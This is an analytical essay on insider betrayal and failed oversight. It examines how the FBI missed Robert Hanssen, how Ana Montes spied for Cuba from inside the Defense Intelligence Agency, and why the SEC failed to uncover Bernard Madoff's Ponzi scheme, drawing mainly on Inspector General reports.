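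His private life seemed to rule out spying. He had six children, went to Mass every day, belonged to the conservative Catholic organisation Opus Dei and spoke against communism. He did not drink heavily, gamble or spend conspicuously. Colleagues apparently did not know that he had bought a stripper a Mercedes and taken her on an official trip to Hong Kong. FBI agents also had little reason to press a security complaint. Government Executive's *FBI valued career advancement over security, report says* (2002) reports that Webster's commission found agents regarded security rules as bureaucratic and security work as a threat to promotion.

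In August 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, Mark Wauck, who was also an FBI agent, came closest to exposing him. Wauck had learned that his sister Bonnie had come across $5,000 among her husband's clothes, with nothing to explain where the money came from. He reported this and other suspicious incidents to a supervisor in Chicago. The two men later gave very different accounts of the conversation, but the Inspector General believed that Wauck had said enough to justify some follow-up. The supervisor dismissed Wauck's concerns. No policy required the supervisor to pass them on, and the FBI had no central office to collect such reports about its agents. Even a brief look at Hanssen's bank account might have exposed him, because he was still taking money from the KGB.

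### The wrong suspect

The FBI learned in late 1986 that the Soviets had arrested Motorin and Martynov, and set up a task force of six to find out how they had been caught. The task force could not work out who at the FBI had had access to the two cases, because the FBI kept poor records of its documents and too many people had ignored need-to-know rules. It therefore investigated nobody, but still reported in September 1987 that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI.

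A second team spent two years on old allegations about moles in the FBI. The team reviewed them in chronological order and had reached only the 1960s by late 1988. The FBI abandoned the project the following summer. A third study examined more than 50 operations that had gone wrong since 1986. Hanssen had betrayed most of the important ones, but the analysts thought a mole in the CIA was the more likely explanation.

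After Ames's arrest, the FBI looked for another mole, who was reportedly even more damaging. It decided early on that the mole also worked for the CIA, and it focused on one CIA officer. The Inspector General thought this focus was understandable at first, given what the FBI knew then. Poor records may also have contributed to the suspicion of the CIA. In 1993 a joint team had listed 40 CIA employees with access to the operations lost in 1985 and 1986, but it had no comparable list of FBI employees.

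A long investigation of the CIA officer produced no conclusive evidence, yet the FBI became convinced of his guilt. Some of his behavior looked suspicious, and the investigators believed an objective and scientific process had led them to him. Senior managers had serious doubts but deferred to the squad handling the case. The CIA might have challenged the FBI's reasoning, but it was not an equal partner in the search. The FBI had information suggesting that the mole might be one of its own employees, but it never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of them.

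The FBI then asked the Justice Department whether the officer could be prosecuted, and sent a 70-page report that described him as the most damaging spy since Ames. Several managers expected prosecutors to refuse for lack of evidence, but the report gave no sign of their doubts. The department was still reviewing the case when the FBI identified Hanssen.

The officer was innocent. The FBI suspected him from at least the spring of 1999 until late 2000, and later cleared him. The Inspector General's public summary does not name him or describe the effect on his career and family, but he plainly came close to being prosecuted for espionage, the crime for which Hanssen later received a life sentence. While the officer was under suspicion, Hanssen sent the Russians information about two FBI sources in their intelligence services.

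### Exposure by a Russian source

The FBI identified Hanssen with evidence from Moscow. FBI director Louis Freeh announced in February 2001 that the bureau had secured "original Russian documentation" of an American spy who appeared to be Hanssen, and that further investigation had confirmed it was him. Crime Library's *Robert Hanssen*, a much weaker source, reports that a former senior KGB officer sold the file in September 2000, and that the FBI found Hanssen's fingerprints on plastic bags in which he had delivered documents. The Inspector General's summary confirms neither point.

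The FBI lured Hanssen back to headquarters with a senior post in computer security so that it could watch him more closely. He started on 13 January 2001. On 12 February, agents found $50,000 that the Russians had left for him at a drop site. They arrested him on 18 February, two months before he was due to retire, after he left a package at another site. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect May Have Revealed U.S. Bugging*, the package included a letter telling the Russians that something had "aroused the sleeping tiger".

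### How much his skill mattered

The Inspector General concluded that Hanssen escaped detection because of weak security and a flawed counterintelligence programme, and that he was no "master spy". Much of his conduct supports this. In 1986 he used an FBI telephone line and answering machine to communicate with the KGB. In July 1993 he approached a GRU officer in the garage of the man's apartment building, introduced himself as an FBI agent and said he had worked for the KGB as "Ramon Garcia". The officer refused his package, and the Russians, who apparently suspected a trap, protested to the US government. The FBI investigated but failed to identify him, while he followed the investigation on the FBI's own computers.

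Just after the arrest, the FBI described him rather differently, reporting the allegation that he had used his training and experience to avoid detection and had hidden his name and employer from his handlers. His anonymity did protect him. A Soviet defector could not simply have named him, and the Inspector General later called recruiting sources inside hostile services the most valuable way to find moles. The long breaks in his spying probably helped too, although he seems to have taken them more out of fear or guilt than as a tactic.

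Both accounts may be biased. The FBI had an interest in describing a formidable opponent, while the Inspector General was looking for institutional faults and had the benefit of hindsight. The Inspector General's account is still more convincing, because a competent security programme would have punished at least some of Hanssen's recklessness. But better rules alone might not have caught him quickly. The CIA had polygraph tests, reinvestigations and the power to request bank records, yet Ames spied there for almost nine years before he was caught.

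### What the FBI had mended by 2007

The Inspector General's 2007 follow-up found significant progress on most of the 21 recommendations made four years earlier. Between 2001 and 2005 the number of people subject to periodic or random polygraph tests rose from 550 to 18,384. About 10,000 employees had to file financial disclosure forms in 2006. Agents on loan to other intelligence agencies now had progress reviews twice a year. The FBI had also recently agreed to create a unit dedicated to finding moles among its own staff, after resisting the idea for several years.

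The FBI still had no fully working central store for damaging information about employees. In March 2005, it had also stopped routinely interviewing references and neighbours during reinvestigations. New federal standards allowed this, and the FBI wanted to clear a backlog. The security officers who interviewed employees received only the questionnaires those employees had filled in. The new plans for information security did nothing to stop someone walking out with paper documents, as Hanssen had.

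The FBI was still using ACS. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, senior officials had lifted many of its access restrictions, which had apparently slowed the investigation. Route Fifty reported that they did so with almost no involvement from security staff. In 2003 the FBI declined to make technical changes to ACS because a replacement was on the way, but it abandoned the replacement in January 2005. The FBI had since improved its monitoring of ACS in ways that are classified, but it had only one official instructor for the system.

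The case of Leandro Aragoncillo tested these reforms. He had served in the US Marines and on the Vice President's staff before joining the FBI as an intelligence analyst in July 2004. He was soon using ACS to collect documents for current and former officials in the Philippines, where he was born. On 5 November 2004 a colleague saw the words "Philippines" and "corruption" highlighted on his screen. She knew his group worked on terrorism, and told the office's security officer the same day, mentioning that people had become more careful since the Hanssen case.

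The FBI now had both a log and an allegation, but the security officer never considered checking the log. He reasoned that nobody would do anything improper on a screen that faced the room, and that Aragoncillo had probably seen more sensitive material at the White House. The officer walked through the office a couple of times and noticed nothing unusual. He later told the Inspector General's team that Aragoncillo's background in the Marines and the White House might have influenced him.

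In March 2005 immigration officials called the FBI to ask why Aragoncillo was intervening in the case of a former Philippine police official. The security officer took part in the call but did not connect it with the earlier report until June. Meanwhile, the FBI's Security Division had passed the matter on as possible misconduct unrelated to security. The FBI did not examine the log until early July, when it found that Aragoncillo had regularly searched for his own name. A second check showed that he had printed or downloaded 106 documents unrelated to his work in under three months. The FBI opened an espionage investigation on 13 July, ten months after he had begun misusing the system.

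## Ana Montes: an excellent analyst who was disloyal from the start

Unlike Ames and Hanssen, who turned against their agencies after joining them, Ana Montes had already agreed to help Cuba when the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) hired her in September 1985. She became the leading Cuba analyst at the DIA, which provides intelligence to the US Secretary of Defense and the heads of the armed forces. She passed secrets to the Cuban intelligence service throughout her 16 years there.

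The main public account is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). The inspectors reviewed more than 250,000 pages of documents and interviewed 78 people. They also questioned Montes and read transcripts of more than 40 earlier sessions with her. The government blacked out long passages before release, especially on how the FBI found her. Montes is the main source for her own motives and methods. Her plea agreement required her to tell the truth, but she also seems to have wanted people to see her as principled.

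### Recruited at graduate school

Montes joined the Justice Department as a clerk-typist in December 1979 and soon became a paralegal, working on requests for the release of government records. The FBI vetted her in March 1980. People who knew her described her as loyal, very moral and extremely independent, and she became eligible to see top secret material. This judgement was probably correct, since the Cubans did not approach her for another four years.

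From 1982 she also took a master's course in international economics and Latin American studies at Johns Hopkins University. The United States was supporting the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Montes, like most of the students and professors around her, thought this was cruel and unjust. In the summer of 1984 a fellow student asked her to meet some friends who needed Spanish news articles about Nicaragua translated into English. The student was actually referring to a Cuban intelligence officer based in New York. Over dinner that December, Montes agreed without hesitation to help Nicaragua through the Cubans. She made her first secret trip to Cuba in March 1985, via Madrid and Prague.

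The Department of Justice later charged a former fellow student, Marta Rita Velazquez, with conspiring to spy for Cuba. The indictment alleges that she introduced Montes to the Cuban officer, went with her to Cuba and helped her get the job at the DIA.

It is unclear whether Cuba chose the DIA for her. Montes always insisted that it had not, but during the plea negotiations her own lawyer said the Cubans had specifically wanted her to apply there and had helped with the application. She also applied to other federal employers around that time, including the Naval Investigative Service, which turned her down. On either account, she wanted the job for its secrets, because the papers she saw at the Justice Department were too old and narrow to be much use to Nicaragua.

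### What the vetting found

Unlike the CIA and the National Security Agency, the DIA did not give applicants a polygraph test, and Montes knew this when she applied. A test might not have caught her, since she passed one at the DIA a few years later, as Ames had passed his. But it might have deterred her from applying. The Inspector General cited research on four other spies, none of whom would have applied for a job that required the test.

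Because her unit was short of analysts, the DIA gave her access to some of the most closely guarded intelligence in February 1986, before it had finished her background investigation. It relied partly on the FBI's favourable report from 1980, written before she had met any Cuban intelligence officer. Montes had been honest when she joined the government, but no longer was by the time she joined the DIA.

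The background investigation, which ended in June 1986, raised doubts about Montes's loyalty and honesty. One official had suggested that she was disloyal because she opposed US policy in Nicaragua. She replied that she had never advocated overthrowing the government and that the Constitution gave her the right to criticise it. She had also claimed a master's degree on her application, although Johns Hopkins did not award it until 1988, after she had paid off a debt to the university. This was apparently the false claim that led security staff to question her trustworthiness and raise the possibility of dismissing her. Officials could not agree whether it was a security matter or a personnel matter. The security, personnel and legal offices exchanged informal notes, but nobody took formal action, and Montes kept her access.

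In a 1991 reinvestigation, Montes admitted to another lie. She had given the wrong date for an earlier lapse, apparently drug use, because it had happened in 1982, while she was working for the government. The official who assessed the case noted her tendency to "twist the truth" to suit herself and still had some concern about her honesty. But the deception was six years old, and five colleagues and supervisors had praised her, so the DIA renewed her access.

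Montes's false claim to a degree was weak evidence of spying, since plenty of loyal people exaggerate their qualifications. It was stronger evidence that she would lie to security staff when the truth might lose her a job, and they were relying heavily on her answers. In March 1992 she requested her own security file under the Privacy Act, which lets people ask for records the government holds about them. The DIA released all the investigative material in it. She photographed the reports and gave them to the Cubans.

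### Good work and wider access

When Montes started at the DIA, she did not know the difference between a corporal and a colonel. She learned quickly, taking courses and visiting military bases. She also wrote research papers on El Salvador and Guatemala, and her supervisor said policymakers had praised them for their timeliness and clarity. The DIA promoted her repeatedly in her first three years and gave her an award for meritorious service in 1990. Managers began choosing her for difficult jobs.

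Her next promotion took more than ten years, but her assignments became more useful to Cuba. In 1990 she began working full time on Nicaragua. Nicaraguans elected a new president, Violeta Chamorro, that year, and Montes lost her original reason for spying. By then she had come to fear that the United States would find a pretext to invade Cuba, as it had invaded Grenada and Panama. She sought a transfer to the Cuba desk and got it in February 1993. The DIA had also chosen her for a programme for exceptional analysts, which took her to Cuba on official business.

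As the Cuba analyst, Montes briefed senior officials and represented the DIA at meetings with other agencies. She also helped write the directives on what US intelligence officers should find out about Cuba from human sources. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *On trail of a superspy on the payroll of Cuba* (2007) describes her as the intelligence agencies' top Cuba analyst, and her colleagues called her the "Queen of Cuba". In 1997, according to CNN (2016), she won a certificate of distinction, one of the highest awards in US intelligence. George Tenet, then deputy head of the CIA, presented it. The citation praised her for bringing together analysts who worked on Cuba. Montes later said she had found such honours somewhat embarrassing because she had devoted her life to working against the US government.

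Some analysts and managers outside the Defense Department rated Montes's work less highly, and people found her emotional and unyielding about Latin America. But the supervisors who controlled her career were impressed, and the Inspector General accepted that she had contributed a great deal to the DIA's success.

An FBI agent on the case, identified as Lapp in BBC's *Ana Montes*, said Montes's achievements "built up a wall of security around her". They also made her valuable as a spy, because a mediocre analyst would not have been in the room when officials discussed Cuba, so she had good reason to do her job well. Her appraisals were probably fair, but they assessed only her analysis.

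### Why the usual warning signs were missing

Montes spied because she believed that the United States was trying to destroy Cuba and that she had a "moral right" to help Cuba defend itself. She said she would have refused payment, and the inspectors found no credible evidence that she had received anything like the sums paid to Ames and Hanssen. She lived alone in a modest flat. The bank records and financial disclosure forms that could have exposed the two men would have been little help in catching her.

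She also left almost no trail of documents. Guards at the DIA searched bags at random, a practice the CIA had dropped by the time Ames carried out his cables. The searches helped persuade Montes to memorise classified papers and never take them home. According to CNN, she typed what she remembered on her own laptop and copied it to encrypted disks. Every two or three weeks, usually at a weekend, she met a Cuban officer in a restaurant. The searches did not stop her, but they probably reduced what Cuba received, since she could not memorise as much as she could have carried out in a bag.

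Montes believed that the DIA could trace its staff's computer use, so she searched only for subjects she could explain as part of her work. Her work covered most of what Cuba wanted to know. Anyone who read the logs would have found Hanssen's searches strange, but would have taken hers for a diligent Cuba analyst's. The need-to-know rule did not protect the files either, because she needed them for her job.

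Her politics were the only sign related to her motive. US intelligence had learned, partly from an officer who defected in 1987, that Cuba generally recruited people through ideology rather than money. A supervisor in the early 1990s knew that Montes leaned left but never questioned her loyalty. He was wrong about her, but his reasoning was sound, because millions of loyal Americans opposed the Contra war. Montes said the 1986 security interview had taught her to be much more careful about voicing her views, so asking about them also made them harder to observe.

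Her family may have been reassuring too. The Washington Times (2002) reported that her brother was an FBI agent and that her sister, an FBI translator, had helped prosecute a Cuban spy ring in 2001.

### The colleague's report in 1996

On 24 February 1996, Cuban fighters shot down two small planes belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group in Florida. The group had started out searching for refugees at sea but had recently dropped leaflets over Havana. Earlier that month, retired American admirals and generals had toured Cuba on a trip arranged by the Center for Defense Information, a Washington think tank. Montes set up a meeting for 23 February, the day before the attack, where government officials could ask the visitors what they had learned. Around 25 February, a representative of the think tank told the press that the US government shared the blame for the attack.

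One of Montes's colleagues suspected that Cuban intelligence had arranged this sequence of events to influence American opinion, and that Montes had helped. He knew she opposed US policy on Cuba. He had also heard that she took a phone call while working at the Pentagon during the crisis, became visibly agitated and left early. Montes later said she had simply been exhausted. In April the colleague reported his concerns to the DIA.

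Scott Carmichael investigated them and interviewed Montes on 13 November, seven months after the report. She first assumed the interview was part of a routine reinvestigation, and she relaxed when she realised he was asking about the planes. Her answers were satisfactory, and other officials who knew about the meeting of 23 February confirmed her account of it. Carmichael could not substantiate the allegation, and the DIA found no reason to investigate further.

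A routine reinvestigation of Montes really was under way at the time. It had begun in September, and it ended in March 1997 without finding any security concern, even though less than a year earlier a colleague had accused her of helping Cuban intelligence. In May the DIA admitted her to another highly secret programme.

Carmichael had no evidence from outside Montes's working life that could show whether she had a second employer. He could check her story about the meeting, and it held up, but arranging such meetings was part of her job whether or not she was a spy. The DIA had no authority to run a full espionage investigation and would have had to hand one over to the FBI or one of the armed services. The colleague's evidence was thin, because the claim about the telephone call was second-hand and the timing of the meeting could have been chance. The colleague was right that Montes worked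 for Cuba, but the published review does not establish his theory about the planes.

### The clues that fitted her

By April 1998 the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in US intelligence. As in the search that eventually led to Hanssen, investigators first thought the agent probably worked for the CIA. A key lead was that the agent had travelled to the American naval base at Guantanamo Bay in Cuba. The FBI tried to find the journey in travel records, but the military's air transport command routinely destroyed its records after six months. Lapp told the BBC that the Cubans had also disguised Montes's sex by suggesting their agent was a man.

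The word "safe" was another clue. The FBI saw no particular meaning in it, but SAFE was the name of the DIA's classified message system. When the DIA's investigators learned more about the case in September 2000, they began to focus on Montes. The agency later said they identified her the same day they heard the basic facts. Carmichael had interviewed her four years earlier, so her colleague's report may have helped after all. Old travel vouchers confirmed one of her trips, apparently the one to Guantanamo.

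According to the DIA, the FBI at first rejected Montes as a suspect and changed its mind only after several contentious meetings. The Inspector General thought a formal written referral might have persuaded the FBI sooner. The DIA replied that the FBI took eight or nine months, on average, to answer such referrals. The inspectors' more serious criticism was that the agencies' reluctance to share information had let Montes go on spying for years. This criticism is convincing, because somebody at the DIA could have recognised the word "safe" in 1998 as easily as in 2000. A counterintelligence official told the inspectors that luck was the only reason "we caught her".

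The agencies then worked closely together for almost a year to build a case. To avoid alerting Montes, they let her keep much of her access, and in November 2000 the council that prepares intelligence assessments for the whole US government accepted her for a research fellowship. The FBI wanted to watch her longer in the hope of finding other Cuban agents. But after the attacks of 11 September 2001, she was about to join a team supporting the war in Afghanistan, and the director of the DIA refused to wait. FBI agents arrested her at the DIA on 21 September.

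Montes pleaded guilty in March 2002 and received a 25-year prison sentence. The Washington Times reported that she had betrayed four American agents, who the government said were alive and not in a Cuban prison. She left prison in January 2023 (Michigan Public, 2023).

### Whether she slanted her analysis

For more than eight years, Montes helped the US government understand Cuba, the country she was secretly serving. The published text of the Inspector General's review contains no finding that she deliberately distorted the government's view of Cuba, although some popular accounts, such as Infinite Women's *Ana Belén Montes*, say she did. The inspectors were examining the DIA's security, and a separate damage assessment concentrated on which secrets she had exposed, so neither inquiry was mainly meant to check her judgements about Cuba.

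Montes said she had tried very hard not to write anything she could not support with the available intelligence. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but she also had a practical reason to be careful, since mistakes would have damaged the reputation that gave her access. Her rule still left room for bias, because an analyst can support every sentence in a report yet mislead readers by leaving out contrary evidence.

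Suppose Montes had written in 1995 that Cuba's armed forces were too weak to threaten the United States. Russia had cut its aid to Cuba after 1991, so a loyal analyst could easily have reached the same conclusion. Montes also believed that Cuba was no threat, and Havana might have wanted Washington to think so. A reader could not tell from the report whether she had written it out of honest judgement, sympathy for Cuba or loyalty to it. Nor could a reader be sure which way she would slant a report, because a government that fears invasion might want to look either harmless or too strong to attack.

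To prove that a document was stolen, an investigator has to show that it existed, that the suspect had access to it and that someone else received it. Proving that Montes slanted a judgement would be harder, because the investigator would need to know what she would have written if she had been loyal. The best available test would be to compare many of her judgements with facts that emerged later, or with the work of other analysts who had seen the same intelligence. Errors that consistently favoured Cuba would be good evidence of bias, but they would not prove intent, since a loyal analyst who sympathised with Cuba might make the same ones. Agreement from other Cuba specialists would not clear her, because some of them had probably learned from her. Her work on the intelligence directives would be even harder to assess, because if she had steered American officers away from asking a question,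 there might be no trace of it.

Victor Manuel Rocha, a US diplomat, had even more scope to influence policy. According to the Justice Department, he admitted that he had secretly worked for Cuba since 1973, eight years before he joined the State Department. He later served on the National Security Council staff and as ambassador to Bolivia. After leaving the State Department in 2002, he advised the US military command responsible for the region that includes Cuba. Like Montes, he was disloyal before he joined the government, and vetting did not stop him. In 2022 and 2023 he described his decades of work for Cuba to an undercover FBI agent posing as a Cuban intelligence officer. The Justice Department said his posts had given him the ability to affect foreign policy, but it charged him with acting illegally as a foreign agent, not with espionage. A conviction on that charge did not require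 proof that he had changed any particular decision. In April 2024 a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

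## Bernard Madoff: a record of success that was itself the fraud

The account statements that Bernard Madoff sent his clients were fabricated, unlike Montes's intelligence reports. They listed shares he had never bought and profits he had never made. He sent them from his New York brokerage firm for at least 16 years, until he confessed in December 2008.

By then the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers and money managers, had received six substantial complaints about him. H. David Kotz, the SEC's Inspector General, spent eight months investigating why the agency had still failed to uncover the fraud. His findings appear in the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009), and he summarised them for a Senate committee in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009). Outside experts then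 carried out some of the checks that SEC staff could have made, in the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). The experts already knew about the fraud, so the right check probably looked more obvious to them than it had to the staff.

### How a Ponzi scheme works

In a Ponzi scheme, the operator pays profits to earlier investors with money from later ones. Suppose ten people each give a manager $100,000, and he promises them 12 per cent a year. He invests none of the money. At the end of the year he sends out statements that add up to $1.12 million. Two clients close their accounts, and he pays them $112,000 each, on time. He now has $776,000, while the other eight believe they have $896,000.

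The two who left tell their friends, and five new clients bring in $100,000 each. The manager now has $1.276 million, more than he started with, but the clients' statements total $1.396 million. After another year of invented profits, the statements total about $1.564 million. The gap has grown from $120,000 to $288,000, although nobody withdrew any money that year. It will keep growing as long as the statements show a profit, so the manager depends on new money and on existing clients not withdrawing theirs.

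If the scheme collapsed now, the 13 remaining clients would be missing $288,000 on paper. But they paid in $1.3 million and the manager still has $1.276 million, so they would have lost only $24,000 of their own money, which is the profit the first two withdrew. A real operator would usually have spent some of the money as well.

The ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades* calls Madoff's fraud a $65 billion scheme, which is roughly the total shown on his clients' last statements. Later estimates by the trustee who wound up his firm put the lost principal, meaning money that clients had paid in and never got back, at between about $17 billion and $20 billion. The larger figure still mattered to victims because they had relied on their statements. A couple who had paid in $500,000 and retired because their statement showed $2 million had planned their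 lives around money that did not exist.

It is still unclear when the fraud began. Madoff said when he pleaded guilty that he had started in the early 1990s, but prosecutors and the trustee's accounting expert later traced invented trades back to the 1970s. Kotz thought the SEC could have uncovered the scheme in 1992, which implies it was already running by then. If Madoff told the truth, some early clients made real profits and he turned to fraud later, as Ames turned to spying. If the prosecutors are right, he ran his investment business honestly for hardly any time.

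### Steady returns

Madoff told clients that he used a strategy called "split-strike conversion". He said he bought 30 to 35 large American shares that together moved much like the S&P 100 index. He also said he bought put options, which would pay him if the index fell below a certain level, and sold call options, which obliged him to give up any gain above a higher level.

Suppose the shares cost $100, the puts protect the client below $97 and the calls take away any gain above $103. The client then makes $3 if the market rises by 8 per cent and loses $3 if it falls by 8 per cent (ignoring dividends and the price of the options). The strategy gives up large gains to avoid large losses. It is a real and fairly common technique, which helped make Madoff's story believable.

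Madoff's reported results were good without being spectacular. Over 87 months from January 1993, a fund that invested with him reported gains of 15.6 per cent a year, while the S&P 500 returned 19.6 per cent. But the fund reported losses in only three of those months, and never more than 1.4 per cent, while the index fell in 26 months and lost 14.6 per cent in the worst. This steadiness appealed to cautious people who would have been frightened off by a promise of 40 per cent. A charity that pays its staff from an endowment, for example, has good reason to accept a slightly lower return if it never has to sell after a crash.

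### Where his standing came from

Madoff also had a reputation that did not depend on these returns. According to *The Madoff Case*, an unsigned online history, he founded his firm in 1960 with $5,000 and made it one of the largest market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell shares for other brokers. That business was real and filled the 18th and 19th floors of a Manhattan office building, while a few clerks and one programmer ran the fraud behind a locked door on the 17th. The brokerage was good evidence that Madoff understood markets, but not that the shares on a client's statement existed. Time's *Harry Markopolos really did have the goods on Bernie Madoff* suggested that the SEC's regulation of the brokerage might also have given some investors confidence in the unregulated side business.

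Madoff had chaired the NASDAQ stock market and sat on SEC advisory committees. Well-informed people evidently respected him, but they wanted his knowledge of trading and had no need to inspect his clients' accounts. These connections also raised the suspicion that the SEC had protected him, especially because a former SEC official had married his niece. Kotz found no evidence that improper connections had influenced the staff who examined him, or that senior officials had interfered.

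Much of Madoff's money came through feeder funds, which collected it from their own clients. In a passage that Time quotes, Harry Markopolos, the fraud's most persistent critic, described them as firms putting their own labels on hedge funds that Madoff secretly ran. Many of the people whose savings ended up with Madoff had therefore chosen to trust a feeder fund rather than Madoff himself.

Madoff also paid people when they asked for their money. In 1992 the SEC suspected one of his associates of running a Ponzi scheme and learned that the associate had placed all the investments through Madoff. The associate's customers all got their money back, which must have looked like proof that the investments were real. As Kotz pointed out, Madoff could have taken the money from other clients. Prompt payment shows only that a manager has cash today, and the operator of a Ponzi scheme has plenty of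 cash until shortly before the scheme collapses.

### One record, counted many times

Markopolos told the SEC a story that he had heard second-hand and labelled as hearsay. A London fund wanted to send accountants from one of the big firms to verify Madoff's results, but Madoff refused, saying that for reasons of secrecy only his brother could audit them. The fund still gave him more than $200 million of its Arab clients' money because the returns were so steady. If the story is true, those clients could easily have believed, wrongly, that professionals had checked Madoff's results.

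Suppose a dentist asks five people whether Madoff is sound, and all five say yes. If one real inspection would cut the odds of fraud by a factor of ten, five independent ones would cut them by a factor of 100,000. But four of the five may have invested because the fifth did. If so, the dentist has learned no more than the fifth person knew. If the fifth had only read Madoff's statements, the dentist has learned almost nothing about whether the shares exist.

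Madoff's satisfied investors were also an unrepresentative group to ask about him. Kotz found that numerous private firms, with no legal power to demand information, had made basic enquiries about Madoff and decided that investing with him was unwise. Someone who asked only his investors would have missed these firms and heard mostly from people who had checked less carefully, or not at all.

Madoff mentioned the SEC's examinations to hesitant investors, and Kotz found that they had encouraged more people to invest. SEC staff relied on the examinations too. When Markopolos complained in 2005, an enforcement official consulted Robert Sollazzo, who replied in *Re* (2005) that his colleagues had already investigated basically some of the same issues. Peter Lamore, who had helped examine Madoff that year, admitted that talk of a Ponzi scheme had left him "a bit spooked" at first, but he concluded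 in his e-mail *RE* (2005) that Markopolos lacked the examiners' "detailed understanding" of Madoff's operations. The examiners had relied on Madoff himself to answer the crucial question of how he carried out his trades.

### One firm in every role

Usually an investment adviser decides what to buy, a separate broker buys it, and a custodian bank holds it and sends the client its own statement. An adviser who invented a holding would need the bank to lie as well. Madoff's firm gave the advice, placed the trades, held the assets and wrote the statements. A client who compared any two of its documents would find that they agreed, because the same people had produced both.

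Some clients tried to check on Madoff. One had his trade records sent straight to its own custodian bank. But Madoff's brokerage produced those records, so the bank only had another copy of what he claimed.

The Depository Trust Company (DTC), a central depository for American shares, had an independent record of Madoff's holdings. The SEC Office of Inspector General's experts used it to check the shares in 14 large companies that he claimed to be holding for Fairfield Sentry, one of the feeder funds, on 26 January 2005. His paperwork showed 35,682,300 shares. The DTC's record showed 90,200, and most of those probably belonged to his market-making business. Even if all of them were Fairfield's, he would have been overstating its holdings almost 400-fold.

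That comparison with the DTC's figures would have proved much less on dates when Madoff's paperwork put Fairfield's entire portfolio in US Treasury bills, because these can be held in American or foreign depositories. Clients also had no legal right to the official trading records that the experts used in similar tests. Their best protection would have been to insist that an independent bank hold the assets, and to leave if Madoff refused.

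Unlike Ames, Hanssen and Montes, who were employees, Madoff was a custodian of other people's money. He was still an insider, but his clients had none of an employer's powers over him. They could not search his office, read his computer logs or move him to a less sensitive post, and his colleagues were his employees. Each client could withdraw their money, but that protected nobody else. In October 2005 an anonymous client told the SEC that they suspected a massive scheme and had decided to withdraw more than $5 million. If Madoff paid, he used other clients' money, and the payment added to his reputation for reliability.

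### Markopolos's arithmetic

Markopolos worked for a rival investment firm that had sold a similar product. Its marketing department kept asking him and his colleagues to match Madoff's returns, and they could not. In 2000 he gave a presentation to the SEC's Boston office, and in March 2001 he sent the papers again, which are preserved in the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001). He offered the SEC three possibilities: Madoff was brilliant or lucky and Markopolos was an idiot; the returns were real but came from another source; or the fund was a Ponzi scheme.

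His main objection was that too few options existed. According to the fund's description, Madoff sold calls and bought puts matching the value of his shares. Each contract covered $100 times the level of the S&P 100 index, which stood at 776.75 on 2 May 2000, or $77,675 of shares. A $3 billion fund would have needed about 38,600 calls and as many puts. That day, all investors on the Chicago Board Options Exchange together had only 102,745 calls and 122,731 puts outstanding.

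Markopolos thought that Madoff managed between $3 billion and $7 billion, or possibly more. By March 2001 journalists were telling his colleagues that the total exceeded $12 billion. The options outstanding in May 2000 give these results:

| Size of Madoff's fund | Contracts needed of each kind | Share of all calls | Share of all puts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 38,600 | 38% | 31% |
| $7 billion | 90,100 | 88% | 73% |
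| $12 billion | 154,500 | 150% | 126% |

The strategy was impossible on that exchange at $12 billion. Even at $3 billion, Madoff would have held about a third of the market, and Markopolos argued that other traders would have noticed and moved prices against him.

Markopolos's calculation did not prove fraud by itself. It left two possible innocent explanations, and the SEC could have checked both. Madoff might have been out of the market on 2 May, since investors said that he sometimes moved entirely into cash. A better test would have used a date on which his own statements showed options. He might also have traded privately with banks, but then some bank must have taken the other side of enormous trades, and the SEC could have asked Madoff for its name and called it. Employees of another investment firm considered this possibility in e-mails that the SEC found in 2004, and thought it inconceivable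 that he could find a partner for so much trading.

Markopolos also objected that the returns did not match the strategy. Someone who owns shares and limits the losses with puts should still lose a little when the market falls sharply. Yet Madoff reported a gain of 0.3 per cent in August 1998, when the S&P 500 fell by 14.6 per cent, and a gain of 2.7 per cent in January 2000, when it fell by 5.1 per cent. A publicly traded fund with a similar stated method had earned 10.3 per cent a year since 1993, about a third less than Madoff reported.

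The main rival theory was front-running, in which a broker who knows that a customer is about to place a large order trades first for himself. This is illegal but produces real profits. Markopolos estimated that a 15-minute view of customers' orders was worth about 12 cents on a $46 share, or roughly a quarter of one per cent, while Madoff reported gains of 1 to 1.5 per cent a month. This argument against front-running is weaker than the argument about options, because a trader who could front-run several times a month might make enough.

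### What the SEC asked

Kotz counted three examinations and two enforcement investigations of Madoff's investment business, and none of them verified his trading with an independent third party.

| Date | Complaint | What the SEC asked, and Madoff's answer | Outside record that could have exposed him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | An associate was offering "100%" safe investments, all placed through Madoff | One investigation and one examination. Staff pursued the associate. Madoff claimed years of steady gains and supplied his own copy of DTC records | The DTC's own copy, which nobody requested |
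| 2000–01 | Markopolos's first two submissions, then two sceptical press articles | No inquiry, and no questions for Madoff about the claims | The DTC's records, or exchange data on options |
| 2003–04 | A hedge fund manager doubted the options trading and the returns | The Washington office examined him for front-running. Madoff said he only carried out trades and gave no investment advice | Trading data from the NASD, the brokers' regulatory body. Staff drafted a request but never sent it |
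| 2004–05 | Another firm's internal e-mails doubted his trades | The New York office examined him for front-running and for favouring some accounts. Madoff said he no longer used options and traded partly in Europe | DTC and NASD records, and those of his supposed partners in Europe |
| From late 2005 | Markopolos's third submission, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" | Enforcement staff mainly asked whether he should register as an investment adviser. Madoff credited his returns to "gut feel" | The DTC's records. Madoff gave staff his account number |
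| October 2005 | The anonymous client with $5 million | No separate examination | The DTC's records |
| December 2006 and March 2008 | A "concerned citizen" alleged that Madoff had mixed a dead client's billions with his firm's money, and later that he kept two sets of records | No separate examination | Bank and DTC records of the client's assets |

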